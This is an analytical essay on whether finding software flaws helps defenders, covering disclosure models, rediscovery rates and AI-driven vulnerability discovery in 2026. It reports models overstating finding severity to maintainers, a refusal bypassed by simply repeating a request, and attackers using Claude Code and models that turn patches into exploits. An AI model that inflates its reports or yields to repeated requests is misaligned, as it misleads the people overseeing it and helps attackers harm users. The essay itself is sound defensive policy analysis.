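A well-known argument against hunting for flaws comes from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which a journal published in 2005. Rescorla imagined a researcher who is the first to discover a flaw in a widely used program. If the researcher reports it, the maker releases a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines that lack the patch. Rescorla called the cost of this public phase Cpub. If the researcher says nothing, no harm follows unless an attacker also finds the flaw, which has probability p. The attacker then uses it in secret, at a cost of Cpriv, until someone notices. At that point the maker releases a patch, and the public phase follows anyway. Reporting therefore reduces harm only if

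p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub.

The public cost depends on a race between installation and attack, so it helps to split it up. Suppose that all users install the patch T days after its release, that attackers need d days to turn it into an attack, and that they bother to do so with probability q. One unit of harm is what attackers do in a day of open attacks on unpatched machines, and S is the harm from secret attacks before a patch exists. Then

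Harm if defenders find and patch the flaw = q × (T − d), or 0 if T is less than d

Harm if defenders leave the flaw unfound = p × (S + T)

The formula for an unfound flaw does not include the delay d, because an attacker who found the flaw first already has an exploit. For example, let p be 20%, q 100%, d 7 days and S 100 units.

| Days to install (T) | Harm if found and patched | Harm if left unfound |
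|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 21 |
| 30 | 23 | 26 |
| 60 | 53 | 32 |
| 120 | 113 | 44 |

With these numbers, finding the flaw is better if users install the patch within about 34 days, and worse if they take longer. In general, the break-even point is

T = (pS + qd) / (q − p).

If q is no larger than p, there is no break-even point, so finding the flaw is better however slowly people install the patch. Even at a q of 50%, users would have 78 days to install it. Rescorla's inequality leaves this out because it uses the same public cost in both cases. Attackers may ignore a patch for an obscure flaw, but someone who has already used a flaw to break into machines has shown that it is worth using.

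The harm from secret attacks, S, matters just as much. Rescorla thought it was fairly small because break-ins alert administrators, and he cited an estimate that about a month passes between an attacker's discovery and a leak. Ablon and Bogart (2017) give reason to doubt this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organization RAND. They examined more than 200 exploits from a private group and estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after the flaw's discovery. About a quarter last less than a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. An exploit that nobody uses does no harm, but a careful attacker could go unnoticed for that long. A critic in an email thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?* raised a different danger, a worm that spreads through an unknown flaw before anyone has a patch or even a workaround.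 The break-even point falls to 11 days if S is 10 instead of 100, and rises to 259 days if S is 1,000.

### Does software run out of flaws?

The probability p depends on how many flaws the program has. If attackers find five flaws at random, their chance of finding any particular one is 50% in a program with ten flaws and 0.5% in a program with 1,000. In the program with 1,000, fixing a flaw protects users only if they install the patch within about seven and a half days, which is hardly longer than attackers need to build an exploit from the patch.

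If defenders were using up a limited supply of flaws, reports of new ones should become rarer as a program ages. Rescorla looked for this in a US government database and found no clear decline for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The samples were small, so this is weak evidence that the supply was not shrinking.

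Rescorla then fitted a curve to all 1,391 usable records, although this exaggerated the decline. The paper gives the resulting half-life of a flaw as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another. The fitted average of 48.6 months actually implies about 2.8 years, and the chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year is

1 − e^(−12/48.6) ≈ 22%.

Even assuming that someone eventually finds every flaw, Rescorla doubted that reporting flaws was worthwhile, because later harm is preferable to harm now. At discount rates of 3% to 12% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if a flaw costs at least 12% to 52% more when an attacker discovers it than when a researcher does. Rescorla thought even a 12% difference unlikely. But if attackers can use a flaw in secret for years, the difference would easily exceed 12%.

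Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found better evidence that old code improves. They followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the code in the latest version, 61% was older than the first version they studied and had not changed since. The old code accounted for 62% of the reported flaws, enough to test whether it was running out of them, and there was strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports had fallen. In new or altered code, people had reported at most about one flaw per 30,000 lines, but that number was bound to rise as they found more.

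Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the browser Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Defenders can therefore reduce the number of flaws in unchanged code, though every new feature may add more.

Counting flaws also doesn't measure the full benefit of finding them. In a 2004 email reply to Rescorla, Ariel Waissbein argued that the security community learns from its mistakes and develops general solutions, which can prevent many flaws at once. Rescorla had partly allowed for this in his paper, where his conclusion covered routine reports of familiar kinds of flaws. He wrote that research into new kinds of flaws and into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

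### Why rediscovery rates differ

Two studies from 2017 differ widely on how often a second party finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the private group's flaws other people had found and made public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two parties reported the same serious flaw to a software maker.

| Flaws | Found again within about three months | Within a year |
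|---|---|---|
| Private exploit collection (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Chrome browser (Herr and colleagues) | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Across 2,679 records, which also covered Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL, Herr and colleagues found a rediscovery rate of 12.7%. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* had reported 15% to 20%, based on the first version of their paper. Herr and colleagues lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox after checking the records by hand. Some of Chrome's apparent rediscoveries were Google's fuzzing system reporting the same bug repeatedly.

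Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in the kinds of flaws. The private group chose flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, while people report many kinds to software makers, including easy ones that several researchers are likely to notice. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups also use different methods, because fuzzing and manual analysis often find different flaws. About 60% of the private group's flaws were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues studied only open-source software. The RAND sample was also small, and only about 127 of its flaws had accurate dates.

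Herr and colleagues probably missed many rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public, and criminals don't report flaws at all. Some records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's rediscovery rate was only 3.5%, based on 57 flaws, but its records list only one discoverer for Heartbleed, even though two groups found it within days of each other.

Neither study measured p, the chance that attackers will find a flaw that defenders have found. Suppose attackers have 200 flaws, defenders have 2,000, and 12 are on both lists. Defenders have then found 6% of the attackers' flaws, but attackers have found only 0.6% of the defenders', which corresponds to p. Ablon and Bogart's rate corresponds to the 6%, since it measures how quickly public research makes a secret collection useless, and p could be much lower. Herr and colleagues' rate comes from people who all report flaws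 to makers, so it may not include any attackers.

If the rates were good estimates of p, the break-even point in the example would be about 14 days at the RAND rate of 5.8%, 23 days at the combined rate of 12.7% and 37 days at Android's rate. Depending on the study, users would thus have from two to five weeks to install a patch before finding the flaw did more harm than good.

How soon flaws are rediscovered also affects how fast makers should patch them. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports that arrived within a year came in the first month. This early peak may partly reflect patches, which end the reporting. Still, a maker that takes three months to patch a flaw gives attackers considerable time to find it themselves.

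### What happens when both sides search harder?

Automation lets attackers and defenders both find more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled this for a program with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If both search at random, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. With ten flaws, an attacker and a defender who each find two leave the attacker 1.6 zero-days on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds eight, the number is back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More searching first helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. It later helps the defender, because few flaws are left that only the attacker knows.

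A defender of large software may need to find nearly every flaw before automated searching offers much protection. In a program with 1,000 flaws, if each side independently finds 990, the attacker still has about ten zero-days and may need only one. The defender also has to find new flaws faster than programmers add them, a requirement the basic model omits.

Defenders benefit when both sides find the same flaws. If both run the same tool and it finds the same five of ten flaws, the attacker has no zero-days, compared with 2.5 on average if each side had found five independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might well produce more overlap than people do. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but expected it to favor defense in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws.

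Their model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. That holds only for users who install the patch. On a machine that never gets patches, an attacker can use every flaw that either side has found, provided the defender's finds become public. If each side finds five of ten flaws, the attacker can use 7.5 on average. If the defender finds all ten, the attacker can use all ten. Defensive research therefore increases the risk to users who don't install patches, even though it protects those who do.

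### The advantages of each side

Defenders can avoid the installation problem by testing software before its release. A fix at that stage leaves no old copies for attackers to target, so it removes the whole expected harm, p × (S + T), and the only downside is the work involved. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, defenders of complex systems are unlikely to find every flaw before attackers do, but the organizations that develop the software can check it for common errors first.

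Makers of closed-source software have another advantage because they can see the source code and attackers usually can't. Both sides can read open-source code, and according to Garfinkel and Dafoe, research on which side benefits more from its publication is inconclusive. Makers of closed-source software can also fix a flaw in a regular update without announcing it. Rescorla doubted this would keep the flaw secret, because of persistent rumors that attackers took updates apart to see what had changed.

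*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists as an advantage for attackers that they need only one success, and as an advantage for defenders that attackers must get through all of the defenses. Both can be true because a computer may have several layers of protection. Any one of many flaws may be enough to get past a single layer, but an attacker with a 50% chance of getting past each of three layers has only a 12.5% chance of getting past them all. Finding flaws is therefore only one way to defend a system, and adding a layer can reduce the harm from flaws that nobody has found.

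Attackers also don't have to keep a service running. If an exploit fails nine times out of ten, the attacker can often try again. A hospital can't accept a patch that crashes one machine in ten, so it has to test patches first, which increases T.

### How AI changes the variables

AI makes attackers better at finding flaws, which raises p and gives defenders more reason to search. If p rises from 20% to 50% in the first example, the break-even point moves from 34 days to 114. Both sides also use many of the same language models, which may increase the overlap between their findings.

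AI also makes it easier to attack people who haven't installed a patch. Ablon and Bogart found that the private group took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit for a flaw it had found, with a range of one day to 955. If d were 22 days, the break-even point in the example would be about 52 days. If AI cut d to zero, the break-even point would fall to 25 days. Users would then have about half as long to install patches, but defenders would still come out ahead if users patched quickly.

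A change in q, the chance that anyone uses the patch for an attack, could have a larger effect. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), AI that replaces human labor could remove a bottleneck and allow far more attacks. If attackers now ignore 90% of patches because they lack people, and users take 60 days to install the fix, the expected harm is 5 if the flaw is found and 32 if it isn't. If AI lets attackers use every patch, the expected harm from finding the flaw rises to 53, and leaving it unfound becomes better. Organizations that install patches slowly would lose the protection they now get from attackers' limited time.

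For defenders, AI has mainly sped up patch writing, as in the AI Cyber Challenge. This helps most when attackers are already using a flaw, because S keeps growing until a patch exists, but it has little effect on T.

In *AIs as Computer Hackers*, Schneier recalled predicting in 2018 that AI would help defense more than offense, at least in the short term, because defense suffered most from its dependence on people. This is plausible for finding and fixing flaws, but much of that dependence remains as long as people have to approve and test each update.

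### What a contest can change

Contests can improve the tools for finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches, so they can affect p, d and the time needed to write a patch. Herr and colleagues note that when a fuzzer is widely available, attackers are more likely to use it too. If maintainers never run a released tool, its release therefore only raises p.

When a contest uncovers flaws in real products, its reporting rules also affect S, as the contrast between Pwn2Own and the Tianfu Cup suggests.

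Contest organizers can't control how quickly a hospital installs updates, how much new code programmers write or how many criminals are looking for victims. They can speed up installation a little by rewarding patches that don't break or slow down a program, since administrators have less reason to delay those. They can also choose tasks for which slow installation doesn't matter, such as the AI Cyber Challenge's searches for flaws in recent changes. A developer who runs a system that does this on each change before release can fix flaws before they reach users.

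## What do records of real attacks and repairs show, and how much traces back to the competitions?

By late 2026, AI models were finding flaws far faster than volunteers could fix them. Large companies kept up better because they could patch their own code. Attackers also used AI, and some broke into real organizations. Only a small part of this record clearly traces back to an automated hacking contest, and all of that part is defensive. The jump in flaws found in 2026 fits the arrival of stronger language models much better than it fits the contests.

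### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic publishes the most detailed count of what happens to flaws that AI finds. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws before similar models became widely available. It also uses Mythos and its other models to search open-source projects, and tracks those findings on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

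| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not counted |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checked it. Not every report went through every stage, as 3,225 skipped outside review and went straight to maintainers. Only 1,862 went through the firms, so about 4,100 confirmed findings had apparently not reached a maintainer yet.

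In May 2026, the same dashboard had shown 23,019 candidates and 97 patches, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). Over about the next five months, the models added about 91 candidates a day and maintainers released about three patches a day. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch everything Anthropic had already reported. The real backlog is smaller, since some reports are wrong, duplicate others or describe bugs that maintainers don't think need fixing.

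Critics doubted the results early on. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objected that Anthropic would not release details. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

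Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers released, even if they never answered the report, so 629 is the better estimate of patches. VulnCheck has better reason to question the 94.2% rate of valid findings, which covers only the 17% of candidates that the outside firms reviewed and counts a bug as valid even if someone else had already reported it.

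VulnCheck also noticed that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November. It thinks other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If so, rediscovery is common, because the duplicates are about 23% of all findings in the ledger, close to the highest rate researchers measured in 2017. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may only reflect when it recorded the duplicates.

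### Companies that patch their own code

The Glasswing partners, who searched their own products, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most partners had not published how many flaws they had fixed, so these counts are weak evidence of better protection. Mozilla, which did publish a count, fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos.

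Google's record goes back further. Google's *A summer of security* (2025) reports that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, had found its first flaw in real software by November 2024. Google Cloud recounts that when Google's analysts later saw signs that attackers were about to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database, Big Sleep helped identify the flaw in time to stop them. This protected users more than most discoveries do, because attackers already had the flaw. By contrast, when Google announced 20 other flaws found by Big Sleep, maintainers had not yet fixed them, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*.

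In 2026 Google used a newer system, based on its Gemini model, to look for security bugs in its Chrome browser. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that two releases fixed a total of 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 combined, and that the year's total had passed 1,800 by late July. One of the bugs had been in the browser for 13 years.

Google (2026) lists the steps that follow after a flaw enters Chrome's code: someone finds it, assesses it, fixes it and releases an update, and then the user's browser restarts and applies the update. Google controls every step except the restart. Fixes to an open-source library take a much longer path to users because other companies build the library into their products, and each must release its own update.

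Much of the difference in repair rates probably comes from who owns the code. Businesses that used Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, mostly in their own code. In May, maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, although many of those reports were recent. Checking flaws carefully before reporting them also helps. Cornelißen's own small project has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, each with evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. By its own count, 80% now have a fix.

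### Overworked maintainers

Serious bugs found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of them are volunteers, and they have to read a false report before they can reject it.

In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, described spending hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos, of which only one was a vulnerability, and a minor one. VulnCheck counted 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl's maintainers had published. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl, which every system had failed on in part of the AI Cyber Challenge, is unusually well tested, so other projects may get a larger share of useful reports.

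The models also tend to overstate severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. When nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings give maintainers little help in deciding which reports to read first.

Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public. This saves its developers work, but attackers can read those reports as soon as the developers can.

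Some projects have taken breaks. Curl did so in the summer, and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, suspended its security work from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026) wrote in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency occurred during the foundation's break. The foundation still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far, all in the first half of the month.

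The US government's vulnerability database is also overloaded. Its staff add details to published flaws to help organizations decide what to patch first. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 2026 the staff have prioritized flaws that attackers are known to use and software that the government uses or considers critical (Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026)). Most of that growth came before Mythos existed, so AI has added to an existing overload.

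Anthropic plans to move its support gradually from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

### Did hurried patches cause outages?

More patches also mean more chances to break something. In November 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Experts told reporters that emergency patches had become a major cause of some outages.

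That month, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase's payments, Apple's App Store and a classified NSA network. A fault at the US aviation regulator stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) examined whether AI was involved.

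Only one of these cases has good evidence of hurried patching. In October, an alert had warned of serious flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after the alert had kept some systems from restarting properly and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself cited "scheduled routine maintenance".

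Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. It did not say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Neither mentioned a security patch. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them.

An outage of a few hours usually costs less than a serious break-in, so even the NSA case is a weak argument against patching. But an administrator who has had one bad update has good reason to test the next one for longer, which gives attackers more time.

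### Attacks that used AI

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that the company had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code to do much of the work with little human direction. They tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases (The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025)). Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts.

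In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, and a criminal group had planned to use it against many victims at once. The group's own mistakes probably hindered the attack, and Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which released a patch (SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026)). Google found no sign of the planned mass break-ins, so this case is better evidence of attackers' ability than of harm.

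Google's analysts also found state-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to research flaws, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. By September, Google was warning that AI let attackers with few resources operate on a scale once limited to governments, according to Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from asking chatbots for help to running teams of autonomous agents. An index of security reports lists 37 labeled groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, though some may not have been hacking.

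These are mostly AI companies' reports of misuse they detected. Companies that investigate break-ins saw less of it, at least in 2025. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations that year. Exploits were the most common way in, at 32% of intrusions, but Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Most successful break-ins still came from human error and badly run systems. Mandiant's investigations predate the stronger models of 2026, so its conclusion may already be out of date.

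### How long until attackers strike?

Published figures on the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack seem to contradict each other.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to attack (Google) | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Median time from publication to known attack (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |
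| Share of attacked flaws used by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in early 2026 |
| Flaws attacked within 31 days of publication, per half-year (VulnCheck) | 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 | About 200 in early 2026 |

The Google figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). An average of −7 days means that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch existed, but attackers were not necessarily that fast with every flaw. A single zero-day that attackers used for 100 days before its patch would offset ten flaws first attacked ten days after their patches, bringing the average to zero.

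The VulnCheck figures come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) and describe 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of attacked flaws in the first half of the year. Flaws in systems for managing websites make up a third of that list. Attackers often exploit such flaws later than zero-days in the equipment Mandiant's clients use, which may explain much of the gap between the two measures. Neither measure covers the many flaws that nobody attacks.

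Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reported that attacks on serious flaws had more than doubled and often came within days. VulnCheck's count of early attacks hardly changed, so the size of the increase depends heavily on which list is used. But all these sources agree that waiting weeks to patch an important system is dangerous. Under a US government directive, federal agencies must now fix the riskiest flaws within three days. The median time to a full fix in Verizon's study was 43 days.

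Figures from the first half of 2026 were also somewhat reassuring about publishing flaws. The number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous half-year, but the number that attackers used rose only 10%. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with the help of AI and found evidence of attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. One of the 14 was a critical flaw that Claude had found in Ghost, a publishing platform. By November, attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

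If so few flaws attract attacks after publication, searching for them does more good than harm even where users patch slowly, unless attackers would have been even less likely to find them on their own. But not all attacks are known, and attackers often start months after publication. AI could also raise the share. Google's November report described attackers using language models to work out flaws from patches, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can do the same with other public clues, so open-source projects can no longer count on keeping a flaw secret while preparing a release.

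### Which cases trace back to a contest?

A case has a direct link to a contest if someone used the contest's code, data or flaws, or if contestants built the tool by continuing their contest work. The link is indirect if a contest plausibly shaped the tool through training material or methods, but nobody has shown how much.

| Case | Known result | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Released systems from the AI Cyber Challenge | About 45 fixes | Direct (code and people) |
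| Microsoft's MDASH | Flaws found in Microsoft's code, total unknown | Direct (people) |
| Anthropic's search of open-source software | 629 patches | Indirect (possible training tasks) |
| Google's Big Sleep and Chrome system | Part of more than 1,800 Chrome fixes in 2026 | None found |
| Espionage with Claude Code | A few of about 30 targets breached | Indirect at most |
| Criminals' zero-day exploit | Patched, mass attack apparently failed | None found |
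| State groups' research with AI | Unknown | None found |

Microsoft could be the most important case. Members of Team Atlanta built MDASH there, and Microsoft fixed 1,200 flaws in November. If MDASH found a large share of them, the contest contributed to more repairs in that month than its released systems have produced in total. Microsoft hasn't published how many MDASH found, and Mythos, which Microsoft can use through Project Glasswing, may have found some of them.

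The competitions' link to Anthropic's models is much weaker. It consists of Bugcrowd's training environments and published solutions to contest puzzles, and no public evidence shows that either made the models better at hacking. If either did, it helped both attackers and defenders who use Claude, including the spies who used it in September 2025 and the engineers who patch Firefox.

Google's own history of its tools lists the use of language models to improve fuzzing in 2023, an early bug-finding agent called Naptime in 2024, Big Sleep in 2025, and the Gemini system in 2026. It includes no contest among these steps. Google supplied models to the AI Cyber Challenge's teams and could have learned from them, but Naptime came out before the contest's semifinal.

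The clearest link between any contest and an attack is still the iPhone exploit from the first Tianfu Cup, which came from human contestants. No automated contest has a comparable link to an attack.

### Better models, paid tools or state programs?

Mozilla's two searches for flaws in Firefox are the nearest thing to an experiment. Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Its engineers may have put more effort into the second search, but the new model was the most obvious change.

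Timing supports this explanation. The first systems from the AI Cyber Challenge became public in August 2025, but Chrome's surge began in April 2026, after Google had built a system on a stronger model of its own. The surge should have begun sooner if the released code had driven it. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft also all reported sharp increases within the same year, whereas companies that hired contestants should have pulled well ahead of the others if the contest code were the cause. A contest could still have influenced all three by helping to train the models.

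The new ability spread through commercial tools. The spies used Claude Code, an ordinary product, and companies buy scanning services that do much of what the contest systems do but are easier to set up.

Government programs better explain the most skilled attacks. In its review of zero-days in 2025, Google Cloud noted that groups linked to China had used more of them than any other country's groups for nearly a decade. It attributed only nine of that year's zero-days to criminals. The Chinese state's claim on flaws that Chinese researchers find, and therefore contests like the Tianfu Cup, contributed to China's record, but those groups were already active before the Cup began.

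Defense and attack both kept advancing between DARPA's two contests, from 2016 to 2023, which is rough evidence that the contests didn't drive the whole field. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 and was using language models for fuzzing by 2023. In Google's data, the average time from patch to attack fell by 64 days from 2018 to 2024 and by six more in 2025, so attackers were already getting ahead of patches before any finalist of the second contest released a system.

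The check has serious limits. People from the first contest were still working in the field throughout those years, Driller and angr were still in use, and some of the contest's effects may have taken time to appear. China also held at least seven robot contests during the gap. The comparison shows that the field did not need a DARPA contest every few years, but it does not show that the contests had no effect.

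An increase after 2023 would not have proved the opposite either. VulnCheck recorded many more attacked flaws from 2024 on, just as the second contest was starting. Garrity attributes this mainly to companies that had begun to publish far more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a system for building websites, so the increase may reflect better records rather than more attacks.

### Why contest tools could go unnoticed

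No public report seems to show an attacker using a system built for the competitions, but this is weak evidence that none did. A bug-finding system runs on the attacker's own computers, usually long before the break-in, so the victim sees at most the exploit. An exploit for a flaw that Mechanical Phish found would look much like one for a flaw that a person found, especially if the attacker had a language model rewrite it.

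Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because the attackers used accounts on its service. No company monitors a program that someone has downloaded. Most of the newer contest systems are a partial exception because they send requests to commercial models, whose providers might notice misuse. An attacker can avoid this by switching to a model that runs on private computers.

Investigators also keep much of what they learn private. When someone breached an unclassified CIA system in November 2026, the public learned of it from an anonymous source, and nobody said who did it or what tools they used.

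The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attackers have not used contest code. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that attackers have used it, and a 5% chance that such use would become public. After hearing of no case, that person should still put the probability of use at about 49%. If the chance of exposure were 80%, the probability of use would fall to about 17%. For software that leaves no trace on the victim's systems, the true chance of exposure is probably much closer to 5% than to 80%.

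Defenders' use of contest tools, by contrast, is easy to see because the builders publish their fixes, companies advertise their prizes, and maintainers publicly thank the builders. The public record would therefore show more benefit to defenders even if attackers had benefited equally. The better reason to doubt that contest code has helped attackers much is that they have had easier alternatives, first free fuzzers and now commercial models.

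## What should be published about AI models' hacking abilities?

Attackers who have a good commercial model hardly need old contest code, so the most important publication decisions are now about the models. Developers and testers should usually publish how well a model hacks and how they measured it, because a determined attacker can learn the model's abilities by trying it. They have better reasons to hold back exploits for unpatched flaws, the tasks in their hardest tests and, for a few months, access to the strongest models. The delay in access only helps if defenders use it to get patches installed.

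### What attackers and defenders gain

| Release | What attackers gain | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A guide to choosing a model | Warning, and a check on developers' claims |
| Tasks | Material for training a model to attack | Tests they can repeat, and training material |
| Solutions and exploits | A working attack on anyone who hasn't patched | Proof that a flaw is serious, and a test for its patch |
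| Agent code | Less engineering work | Less engineering work |
| Access to the model | New flaws and exploits on demand | The same, plus help with patches |

Governments now publish scores for named models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though well behind the strongest closed US models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, also compares prices. One long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

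A criminal could use these scores to choose a model, but could learn much the same from a few days of experiments. A hospital or a small software company has nobody to run those experiments, so publishing the scores probably helps defenders more.

Developers publish scores in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Some cards include results from outsiders, but the developer may have edited the text. For example, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted a summary of the assessment, and Anthropic reviewed it and could edit it before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

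Practice varies more for tasks. Cybench and CyberGym, two widely used benchmarks, are open to anyone. AISI describes its test networks but keeps them private. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Publishing only descriptions and results lets outsiders follow progress and keeps developers from training on the tasks, but outsiders can't check the networks for mistakes like the one that gave models a head start on AISI's Zero Energy network.

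Exploits for contest puzzles are harmless, but testers who find flaws in real products usually follow coordinated disclosure. This protects users less than it used to, because the patch can reveal the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on security fixes that were already public in the Firefox browser's code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test, reports in its newsletter that Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

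Better agent code once raised models' hacking scores enormously, but by 2025 extra engineering often made little difference. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) still argues that testing a model without its tools understates the risk, because attackers use the whole system. Both can be true if good general-purpose agents are now easy to get. In that case, a model is much more dangerous with an agent than without one, but publishing another agent adds little risk.

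Access to the models matters most. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to the organizations in Project Glasswing. Companies that sell access more widely can monitor users, block some requests and ban accounts. AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently gives up all of these options. Safeguards trained into the model are also weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, it complied after being asked again a few times.

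### Do the rules for software flaws fit AI?

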